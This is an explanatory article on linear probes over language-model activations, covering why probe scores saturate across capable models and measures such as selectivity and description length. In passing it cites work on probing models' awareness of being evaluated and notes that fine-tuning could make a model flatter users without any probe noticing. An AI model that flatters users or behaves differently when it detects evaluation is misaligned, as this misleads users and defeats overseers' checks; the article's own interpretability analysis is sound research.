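# Linear probes: why they can fail to tell capable models apart, and why they find only what they are told to look for

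## What a linear probe measures and how it is used to compare models

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or which language it is in. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, then a very simple rule is enough to recover the property from the activations. Probes take little compute to train and each one yields a single number, so researchers also use them to compare different networks, or earlier and later versions of the same network.

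The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network at once. Similar experiments on language had already begun, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method, traces them to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

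### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer rewrites the vector at every token position and mixes in information from earlier tokens. For a given input, the vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model produces 320 activations, each typically a few thousand numbers long. The mapping from inputs to activations at a chosen layer is called the model's representation at that layer.

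Training a probe requires choosing a layer and a token position. The last token is a common choice because, in most language models, it is the only position whose activation can reflect the whole sentence. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used the last token, usually a punctuation mark, in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) instead averages activations over all positions.

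Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, measured how much the choice of token affects a probe's results. They trained probes at the word where a grammatical error becomes definite ("likes" in "These dogs likes to jump"), at the token just before it, and at the final punctuation mark. Probes at the token before the error found only noise, since there was not yet an error to detect. Probes at the final mark succeeded on more kinds of error than probes at the erroneous word, but the latter were more accurate on average where they succeeded.

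### The classifier and its scores

For a property with two values, the probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the predicted probability that the property is present. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Adding b gives the score. For example, if an activation has only two entries, h = (1.2, 0.4), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.82. A score above zero means a probability above one half, so the probe labels this input as having the property. The probe is called linear because its decision boundary, the set of points where the score is exactly zero, is flat: a straight line in this example and a flat surface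 in a real model.

Training a probe means finding w and b. Wang and colleagues began with 50,000 sentences from a corpus of parsed text and a library of old books, and made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They ran both versions through the language model and fitted a probe to tell the intact activations from the damaged ones. Fitting lowers the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), plus a penalty that keeps w small. In the example above, the loss is 0.20 if the property is present and 1.70 if it is absent, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. Only w and b change during fitting, while the model's own weights and activations stay fixed.

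Alain and Bengio point out that this fitting problem is convex, so it has no false minima where the procedure could get stuck. A gap between two models' scores is therefore unlikely to be an accident of optimisation. Some researchers skip the optimisation. Li and Kim, for example, subtract the average activation of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and use the difference as w. For properties with more than two values, the probe has one set of weights per value and predicts the value with the highest score.

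Researchers usually report probe accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. Held-out examples are not used to fit the probe, because a probe with thousands of weights could score well on its training data by memorising it. The other common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive one scores higher, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two positive examples score 1.5 and −0.2, and two negative ones score −0.6 and −1.0. With a threshold of zero, accuracy is 75% because the probe labels one positive example as negative, but AUC is 1 because both positives score higher than both negatives. Wang and colleagues prefer AUC for single sentences because it needs no threshold and suits test sets in which one label is much more common than the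 other.

### Minimal pairs and the comparison protocol

A probe will use anything that correlates with the labels. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes for language proficiency that relied on the language and topic of the learners' texts. The standard precaution is to use minimal pairs, in which the two inputs differ, as far as the designer can arrange, only in the property under study. "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" are such a pair, with the same topic and almost the same words. BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark, contains 67 sets of such pairs, each built around one kind of error.

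Minimal pairs are also used for less tangible properties. In one example from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), both versions contain the same question, whether the model is being evaluated, but one gives the answer "(A)" for yes and the other "(B)" for no. The caveat in the definition matters here because the two versions also differ in the letter, so the designer has to swap the options in other items to keep a probe from learning the letter instead of the property.

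To compare models, a researcher usually runs the same labelled inputs through each one, stores the activations, and fits a separate probe for each layer of each model. Separate probes are necessary because activations can differ in length between models, and even when the lengths match, the same direction can represent different things in models trained separately. Each model then has one score per layer, and the researcher summarizes these scores by taking the best or the mean.

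Comparing models at their best layers deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In the proficiency study, the best probe improved with model size, but when scores were averaged over all layers, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than the 8-billion one. The difference was statistically significant at only one of the layers tested. The best layer's score will also be too high if the same held-out data are used both to pick the layer and to score it. Wang and colleagues picked layers on a separate development set. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), which compares seven models at each one's strongest layer, acknowledges that its selection was not fully independent of the held-out data, and so claims only that the labels are linearly recoverable.

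Fixing the layer in advance avoids the selection problem but creates another. Li and Kim probed only the final hidden layer of each model, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the middle layers generally do best on the same property. A model whose final layer contains little grammatical information would therefore look worse than it is.

### What researchers compare

Linear probes were first used to compare the layers of a single model. Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to. The error was 99% on the raw image, fell at almost every block of layers, and reached 31% after the last. For some other properties, accuracy is high at nearly every layer. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) probed six models for the language of the input and reports accuracies above 90%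 at every layer after the initial embedding.

Other studies follow one model through its training, using saved copies called checkpoints. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) did this for several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. The probes had to recover a binding from the prompt (which item went with which), and guessing would have been right one time in six. Accuracy rose above chance in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but in those with 160 and 410 million it did not reliably rise and ended at or below chance. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) tracked a probe for truth and falsehood across the checkpoints of the largest of these models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used a single layer for seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B and for the released base model,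 to keep the setting constant over training.

Comparisons across model families are harder to interpret because the models differ in size, architecture and training data. Belinkov warns that such results support conclusions about the particular trained models, not about their architectures. Li and Kim, for example, compared 25 models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They fitted probes on example sentences from the linguistics literature and tested them on the 67 BLiMP sets. A probe counted as successful on a set if it beat a probe with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, and model size was the best predictor. Probes can evidently rank models that vary this widely when the test sentences come from a different source than the training sentences.

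The fourth use, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, matters most for safety work. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Since the two versions have activations of the same length, a researcher can fit a new probe to the fine-tuned model or apply the base model's probe to it unchanged. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) did both with four base models. Each had one successor tuned on instructions and one distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. On XSTest, a collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, the base models' probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931. New probes on the successors scored higher in all eight cases, but only by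 0.003 to 0.052. The successors therefore look much like their base models on this one property, though the further training may have changed others.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A high held-out score shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a linear rule can recover it from the activations. It does not show that the model uses the property to produce its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions that the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later step. A high score also does not prove that training put the property there. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Control tasks, in which the labels are random, address the concern that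 the probe itself has done the learning.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene. One method removes the probe's direction from the activation and runs the rest of the model on what remains:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

In the earlier example h·w = 2 and ‖w‖² = 5, so h′ = (1.2, 0.4) − 0.4 × (2, −1) = (0.4, 0.8). Now w·h′ = 0, and the same is true of every other activation after this step, so the probe gives every input the score −0.5 and can't tell them apart. If the model's output gets worse, the removed information mattered. Belinkov reports that Elazar and colleagues repeated this step with fresh probes until little of the property was left, and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily make language modelling much worse. Giulianelli and colleagues, however, used a probe to correct activations and improved a model's performance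 on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Probes therefore find information the model uses in some cases but not in others, and the score alone doesn't show which case holds. Barez and colleagues note that the removal test can also miss information the model uses, because the output may stay the same if the model holds that information in a second place.

Probes can decode information that a model does not use, which also affects estimates of when a model acquires an ability. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that early in Pythia's training, probes could already decode task information that did not yet show in the models' outputs. They attribute the lag to the last step of the model, the matrix that converts activations into next-token predictions, which is still being trained at that stage. Comparing two early checkpoints by probe and by output could therefore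 lead to different conclusions, each correct about what was measured.

Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a different probe or different labels can produce much higher ones. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations during reasoning with 31.85% accuracy, little better than chance. A probe that could also learn how much weight to give each token position reached 87.98%, and fell back to chance with random labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where changing the labels was enough. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75%, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

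### Two separate limits

Linear probes have two limits as a way to compare models, even when the researcher does everything above correctly. First, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so once the probes on several models label nearly all held-out examples correctly, the scores no longer reveal any remaining differences between those models. Second, a probe measures only the property that its labels define, so fine-tuning can change a model in a way nobody thought to label and leave every existing probe score the same. Fixing one limit does not fix the other. A harder test set may separate two models on grammaticality without revealing that one of them has started to flatter users, and a researcher who suspected flattery and labelled it correctly could still find both models at 99%.

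## Why capable models all score near the maximum

Probe scores are called saturated when they are too close to the maximum to tell models apart. This happens partly because accuracy ignores how far an activation lies from the decision boundary, many labels depend on a single word, and test sets are often too small to detect the remaining differences. There is also an argument from information theory that a strong enough probe should score all models alike. The length of the activations, another common explanation, accounts for less than one might expect.

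### How early probes reach the ceiling

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* tests OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with about one billion parameters, every 1,000 steps through the first 36,000 steps of its training. A separate probe for each of the model's 16 layers classifies whether a sentence describes something morally loaded. The dataset has 240 minimal pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Averaged over the layers, accuracy was 58.6% before training, 73.1% after 1,000 steps and 94.2% after 4,000. Over the next 32,000 steps, the model trained on nearly 70 billion more tokens, and average accuracy rose by about one point, to 95.3%.

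Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found an even faster rise in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming code. The probes had to tell whether a piece of Python was doing its grammatical job. For the word "for", one set of prompts contained real loops, and the other mostly had the same word inside a string, a comment or a name. Wilam built such sets for nearly the whole language and probed 164 constructs at four points in training. In the untrained network, the median accuracy was 65.3% and no construct reached 99%. After 1,000 steps, when the model had read 4.2 billion of an eventual two trillion tokens (about 0.2%), the median was 99.8%. At every trained checkpoint, between 145 and 148 of the 164 constructs scored 99% or above, and the lowest score was 90.2%.

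Both studies are recent preprints on small models, and each compares checkpoints of one model, not models from different developers. In both, the probes easily distinguished a trained network from an untrained one, but not an early checkpoint from a much later one.

OLMo's plateau at 95% also shows that the practical maximum can be lower than 100%. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong or arguable, good probes will all score about 95%, even if they recover the intended property perfectly. It is unclear whether such labels explain OLMo's missing five points, because a few weak layers would also lower its average.

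### Accuracy ignores the size of the margin

The margin is the distance of an activation from the probe's decision boundary, counted as positive on the correct side:

m = y (w·h + b) / ‖w‖, where y is +1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent.

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples whose margin m is above zero. A margin of 0.1 counts as much as a margin of 10, so once nearly all margins are positive, increasing them further does not change the score.

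Accuracy levels off quickly as the margins grow relative to their spread. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is 84.1% when μ/σ is 1, 97.7% when it is 2, 99.87% when it is 3, and 99.997% when it is 4. Going from 1 to 2 adds 13.6 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds only 0.13. Real margins may not follow a bell curve, but whatever their distribution, accuracy approaches 100% as they move further above zero.

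OpenCoder's probes behaved this way. Wilam reports a median margin of 3.2 for the untrained network, 13.8 after 1,000 steps, 16.5 after 20,000 and 14.8 at the end of pretraining. The margin grew for 128 of the 164 constructs between steps 1,000 and 20,000, then shrank for 149 of them by the end. Median accuracy at the three trained checkpoints was 99.8%, 99.9% and 99.9%. Because the margins are in each probe's own units, it is hard to say whether the later representations are better in any useful sense, but something in them changed without a matching change in accuracy. Both preprints propose other measures for this reason.

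Switching to AUC does not help, because it also ignores the size of the differences between scores and reaches its maximum once the two groups' scores stop overlapping. In OpenCoder, the median AUC was 1.000 at every trained checkpoint. The loss used to fit a probe is more sensitive. A correctly classified example contributes a loss of 0.049 if its score is 3 and 0.002 if its score is 6, although accuracy treats the two as equal.

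### Many labels depend on a single word

The first layer of a language model receives a separate vector for each token, so word identity is available in the activations of any model, however small or badly trained. If one word determines the label, a probe can succeed by detecting that word, and using a more capable model will improve its score little.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* estimates how well four tasks can be done from words alone. For each task, it includes a simple classifier whose input is which words a sentence contains, with no language model involved. The table compares this classifier with the probes on OLMo-2 1B, again averaged over layers.

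| Task | What differs within a pair | Word-only classifier | First step at 70% or more | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content | one morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96.0% |
| Sentiment | one adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 97.6% |
| Moral content in context | one or two mild words | 63% | 5,000 | 76.9% |
| Grammar | word order, agreement or an auxiliary verb | 59% | 6,000 | 77.4% |

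The probe passed 70% earlier on tasks where the word-only classifier did better. It ended near the maximum only on tasks where a single word carries most of the signal. In the context task, the pairs are built so that no word signals wrongdoing by itself. For example, giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger differs morally from giving it to a wealthy one, but neither "hungry" nor "wealthy" is a moral term.

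Four tasks on one model are not much evidence. The preprint does not establish whether 77% is the limit of what this model represents or of what a linear probe can recover from activations averaged over a whole sentence. Some layers also scored higher than the average over layers. In the released model, trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, the best layer reached 85.8% on the context task.

Part-of-speech labelling, for years a standard probing task, has the same weakness. Context sometimes matters, since "love" is a noun in "love is blind" but can be a verb elsewhere. To measure how much BERT, an early language model from Google, adds to what the word alone reveals, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, trained probes on BERT's activations and on vectors that stay the same wherever a word occurs. BERT came out ahead in only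 five of eleven languages. On a harder task, naming the grammatical relation between two words, BERT was ahead in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. Even a model with a perfect grasp of context would do only slightly better than the fixed vectors on such tasks.

OpenCoder's task is a little different because both sets of prompts contain the same word. Still, an opening quotation mark or comment sign just before the word is probably enough to classify most prompts, and a code model has to learn very early what those marks do if it is to predict code at all.

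### Many dimensions make training data easy to separate

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a flat boundary can separate a set of points. N points can receive two labels in 2^N ways. If the points lie in D dimensions and in general position, which roughly means that they don't line up by coincidence, the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

C(N, D) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1) ].

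A probe with a constant term b can also use boundaries that miss the origin, which adds one dimension. For four points on a sheet of paper, D = 2 + 1 = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that give one label to one diagonal pair of corners and the other label to the other pair, because no straight line can separate the two pairs.

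When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^(N−1), so C(N, D) = 2^N and a flat boundary exists for every possible labelling. With twice as many points as dimensions, a flat boundary exists for exactly half of the labellings. As more points are added, that share drops quickly towards zero.

The OLMo dataset has 480 sentences, and the model's activations have about 2,000 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than sentences, a linear probe can divide the sentences perfectly into any two classes, even classes chosen by tossing a coin. The same is true of any other model with activations this long, unless a coincidence among the activations prevents it. A researcher therefore learns nothing about the model from perfect accuracy on a small training set. Larger datasets avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues, for example, fitted their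 grammar probes to 100,000 intact and damaged sentences, far more than the few thousand dimensions of a typical activation.

This argument applies only to training accuracy, though it is sometimes given as the reason probes score so well. If a coin toss decides each label, a boundary that fits the training sentences will be right half the time on new ones, whatever the number of dimensions. Wilam's control probes with shuffled labels confirm this. Each construct in the OpenCoder study has eight cores, or basic code patterns, which the prompts vary with different names and surroundings. The probes were trained on some cores and tested on others, so memorising a pattern didn't help. Accuracy with shuffled labels was 50%. With the real labels it was 99.8% after 1,000 training steps, and dimension can't explain the difference, because both kinds of probe used activations of the same length.

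A probe trained on random labels stays at chance on held-out examples only if those examples share nothing with the training examples that would help it predict their labels. Some control tasks deliberately give every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe can memorise each word's label and score well above chance on new sentences. This score measures the probe's own capacity to learn.

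### Small test sets cannot resolve the gaps that remain

Suppose one model's probe would get 99.0% of all possible test items right and another's 99.5%. The second makes half as many errors, which could well matter. To detect the difference, a researcher needs roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

test items per model. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ = 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 items. With that many, one probe would make about 47 errors and the other 23.

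Running both probes on the same items can reduce the number of items needed, because only those on which the probes disagree count. If the better probe fails only where the other one also fails, about 1,600 items are enough. If their errors are unrelated, using the same items doesn't help. Real models probably fall in between, since they tend to get the same odd sentences wrong.

Many test sets are much smaller than this. When Li and Kim fitted and tested a probe on a single set of BLiMP, the English grammar benchmark, each run had 400 test sentences. An accuracy of 99% then means four errors, with a standard error of half a percentage point, as large as the difference in the example. (They averaged over 100 runs with different random splits, which reduces the error.) The OLMo study also has separate probes for six kinds of moral content, with 16 test sentences each. After 1,000 steps, one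 of these probes scored 100% and another 87.5%, a difference of two sentences. The preprint rightly draws no conclusion from this. If the main probe used the same proportion of its data for testing, it had 96 test sentences, and a 95% score at a single layer has a standard error of 2.2 points. The small changes in OLMo's accuracy after step 4,000 are within that range.

Sampling error determines how far below the maximum models' scores become indistinguishable, but it does not raise the scores. As margins grow, telling models apart takes more test items, because the same increase in margin changes accuracy less. In the bell-curve model, increasing μ/σ from 1 to 1.25 raises accuracy from 84.1% to 89.4%, which takes about 640 items per model to detect. Increasing it from 3 to 3.25 raises accuracy from 99.87% to 99.94%, which takes about 25,000 items per model to detect.

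Adding test items helps only if they differ substantially. Ten versions of one sentence with the names changed are closer to one item than to ten, because a probe that fails on one will usually fail on all of them.

### Equal information in unequal models

The most general argument concerns information. Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

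I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the label, which is one bit if yes and no are equally likely. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known.

A model computes its activation R from the sentence S, and no computation can add information about the label T that the sentence lacks, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences ever produce the same activation, someone with unlimited resources could work out the sentence from the activation. The activation then contains at least as much information about the label as the sentence does, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two are equal. If the sentence also determines the label, the activation carries the full bit about it, whether the model has 14 million parameters or 14 billion, and even if its weights are random.

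Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild. There are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are very unlikely to get exactly the same vector, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In BERT, each activation depends on the whole sentence. But in most current models, an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so two sentences with the same beginning have identical activations until they diverge. The assumption fails at those shared positions, but it is plausible at the final token.

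A probe gives only a lower limit on the mutual information. The limit is H(T) minus the probe's average loss, in bits, and a better probe brings it closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, against the common advice to keep probes simple. With a strong enough probe and enough data, all models that lose no information would get the same score. They would differ only in how easy the information is to extract, and the paper concludes that researchers still need to define ease of extraction more formally.

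Because a linear probe is weak, it can detect some differences in how accessible information is. OpenCoder's untrained network presumably loses little of the input, yet its probes had a median accuracy of 65.3%. After 1,000 training steps, the median was 99.8%, because training had made the information accessible to a linear rule. Linear probes saturate later than complex ones, but once the information is fully accessible to them in two models, they reach the highest accuracy the input sentence allows on both. They then cannot tell the models apart any better than complex probes can.

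### Models that probes do rank

Scores varied widely in Li and Kim's comparison of 25 language models. Pythia-14m succeeded on nine BLiMP sets (13.4%) and Qwen3-14B on 63 (94.0%). Every model except the smallest succeeded on at least 27.

The design left plenty of room for differences between models. The models vary a thousandfold in size, the probes had to work on sentences from a new source, and Li and Kim say that a more complex probe or a better layer might have extracted more. The 94.0% measures how many kinds of error leave any usable trace in the activations, not how accurately the probes detect them. A probe with 56% accuracy can count as a success when shuffled labels give 50%. Qwen3-14B also missed only four sets, so even a perfect model could beat it by only four.

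Their second experiment used the 40 BLiMP sets that mark the word at which a sentence goes wrong. They fitted a probe on each set and tested it on all 40, giving 1,600 combinations per model. At the final punctuation mark, success ranged from 7.8% for Pythia-14m to 94.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Model size accounted for 59% of the variation. As in the first experiment, larger models generally scored higher, but a different model came first.

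In the second experiment, probes were more accurate when they were trained and tested on the same grammatical phenomenon than when they were tested on a new one. The difference was largest in small and medium-sized models. Testing within one phenomenon therefore inflates the weaker models' scores the most, which makes their gap to the stronger models smaller than it is on the harder test.

Probes can also rank models outside language. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 models trained on DNA sequences, using linear probes on 100 tasks such as recognising which stretches of DNA code for proteins. Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means guessing. The models averaged 0.488 overall and below 0.35 on 28 of the tasks, so most of the benchmark is far from saturated.

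To find out whether the ranking depends on the type of probe, they reran 13 tasks on 11 models with a small neural network in place of the linear probe. Across the 143 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the two probes was 0.964, where 1 would mean an identical order. In the overall ranking, only neighbouring models changed places. But the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 0.178 to 0.132, mainly because the model that did worst with the linear probe gained the most from the neural network. This fits Pimentel and colleagues' argument, although the effect is small and one case doesn't establish it.

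The ranking was less stable across different settings of the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. With full training data, the rank correlation between settings averaged 0.766 and fell to 0.436 in the worst case, though that was between extreme settings. The ranking also depended on the task. Enformer was in the middle overall but came first at predicting where certain proteins bind to DNA. Evo-1-131K, one of the largest models, with seven billion parameters, was among the weakest in several categories. Ledneva and colleagues attribute this to its training on bacterial and similar DNA, while nearly all the tasks concern animals, plants and other complex organisms.

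### When a harder task restores the ranking

GENEB tests the same models on easy and hard tasks, so it shows how difficulty affects the gaps between their scores. The best model at telling coding from non-coding DNA has three billion parameters and scored 0.904, while one with 86 million scored 0.894. On predicting DNA methylation, a chemical marking of the sequence, the best three models scored 0.440, 0.397 and 0.367, and no model with fewer than 300 million parameters exceeded 0.34. A researcher who used only the first task might conclude that size hardly matters for these models.

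A task can also be too hard to tell models apart. When each probe was trained on only one labelled example per class, no model scored above 0.04 on methylation, and the results were as useless for ranking as perfect scores would have been. Tightly clustered scores make rankings unreliable at any level. On one regulatory DNA task where the models were nearly tied, the rankings from linear and non-linear probes were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.082.

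It is hard to predict which tasks will be difficult for a probe. Wilam tried a contrast that should be harder, between "for" in an ordinary loop and "for" in a comprehension, Python's compact notation for building lists. Median accuracy was again 99.9% from the first trained checkpoint on. Even the untrained network scored between 68% and 75%, higher than its median on the original task. A pilot run on the weakest and strongest models is a better guide to difficulty than the designer's intuition. Making a test harder with ambiguous or careless labels doesn't help tell capable models apart, because it lowers the maximum score for every model.

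Saturation is therefore most likely when a word or another nearby cue determines the label, when all the models have trained extensively on that kind of input, and when the test set has hundreds of items rather than thousands. Probe scores can rank the models when the best one scores clearly below the maximum, the weakest scores clearly above chance, and the gaps between models are larger than the sampling error. Tasks that require a probe to combine several words, or to generalize to new phenomena and sources, meet these conditions more often.

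But neither ranking study gives much support for comparing the strongest models. Much of the spread in Li and Kim's results comes from including very small models, and the leading model changed between their two experiments. Among the 11 genomic models that Ledneva and colleagues examined more closely, the top five scored within 0.055 of each other, but changing the penalty on the probe's weights moved the score of one of them, LucaOne, by 0.199.

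## Measurements that still differ when accuracy does not

When probes on two models are about equally accurate, researchers can still measure how well a probe does on meaningless labels, how many examples it needs, how much noise it withstands, or which neurons respond to the property. Each of these measurements has differed between representations whose probes score almost the same. But the measurements sometimes rank the representations differently, and some of the differences have little to do with the property being probed.

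### Selectivity

A probe for parts of speech can score well by identifying each word and memorising its most common label. To measure how far memorising alone can go, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, drew a random part-of-speech tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave all occurrences of the word that tag. If "dog" happens to draw "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. This is their control task, and the measure built on it is

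selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tried it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors. A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly from the first layer and 96.6% from the second. On the control task it reached 71.2% and 65.2%, so selectivity was 26.0 points for the first layer and 31.4 for the second. A version of ELMo with untrained layers above the word vectors had an accuracy of 96.3% and a selectivity of 20.6 points. ELMo's second layer therefore beat the untrained version by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 points in selectivity.

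Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses it to predict the part of speech. A probe on the second layer can rely less on word identity, so if it still does well, it must be using information the network computed from context.

That may be right, but selectivity alone can't establish it. Real accuracy fell by 0.6 points from the first layer to the second and control accuracy fell by 6.0, so the whole gain in selectivity comes from the control task. If real accuracy is saturated for every model compared, selectivity ranks the models by how poorly the probe memorises words from their activations. This is useful for judging how much to trust a probe, but it doesn't measure how well the models represent parts of speech.

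Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe. Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe to a weight matrix of rank 10, which makes it compress each activation to ten numbers before choosing a tag. First-layer selectivity rose from 26.0 to 33.0, a bigger change than the one between layers, while accuracy barely changed. A small neural network in place of the linear probe had 97.3% accuracy but a selectivity of only 4.5. However, when the simplest probe predicted which word another word grammatically depends on, it was slightly more selective on the first layer than on the second (6.7 against 6.2) and also more accurate.

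The most serious objection is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it, which would make control accuracy a property of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and on a copy with all its weights reset at random. The two should have scored about the same if only the probe mattered, but a linear probe's control accuracy dropped from 48.75% on the trained model to 35.76% on the random one, and a neural probe's from 69.58% to 45.71%.

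Li and colleagues ran into this with their own method, which had the lowest selectivity of the three they compared even though it learned the least by itself. They trained a short sequence of vectors to place before the input, so that GPT-2 itself produced the label, instead of fitting a classifier on the activations. The method's selectivity was 19.8 points, against 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random network it tagged only 13.14% of words correctly, hardly better than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), while the linear probe tagged 38.84% correctly.

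Training GPT-2 made the control task easier, but in ELMo the untrained version had the highest control accuracy of all, 75.7%. This is probably because the untrained ELMo kept its trained word vectors, while the reset GPT-2 lost them. In either case, a model can get a lower selectivity score because its words are easier to identify.

Control tasks of this kind also require labels that belong to recurring items such as words. Otherwise, control accuracy on a two-label task stays at 50% for every model, as it did in Wilam's study of OpenCoder. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 50 points, so it saturates when accuracy does.

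### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed far more labelled examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by treating probing as data transmission. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. They count how many bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. The message can be short if the activations make the labels easy to predict.

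Their online code works in blocks. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any compression. Both sides then fit the same probe to that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They refit the probe on everything sent so far, and continue until no labels are left. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1.

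K is the number of possible labels, t₁, t₂, …, t_S are the positions at which the blocks end, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe fitted on the first tᵢ examples assigns. A label takes zero bits to encode if the probe gives it probability 1, one bit if the probability is 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it is 0.01.

Suppose 800 sentences, each with one of two labels, are split into blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits to encode for any model. With model A, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block, 0.95 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth, which adds 15.2, 14.8 and 5.8 bits, for a total of about 136. With model B, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99, and the total is about 244 bits. Both probes are equally good by the last block and would score 100%. The whole difference of 108 bits arises because the labels became predictable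 earlier with model A.

Voita and Titov's code length addresses a problem that Pimentel and colleagues left open, which is how to define ease of extraction. They explain that mutual information limits how far the labels can be compressed, but the code also includes the bits needed to find the rule that predicts the labels from the representations. The number of these extra bits is the online code length minus the loss, in bits, of a probe fitted on all the data.

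They tested the method on the same ELMo layers and part-of-speech data as Hewitt and Liang, with about 950,000 training words and a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell in the table gives the result for the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online code length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
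| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, which makes selectivity negative. But the code for the real tags was much shorter, because the probe could learn them from fewer examples. The first and second layers differ by 0.2 points in accuracy, but the code for the second is about 20% longer.

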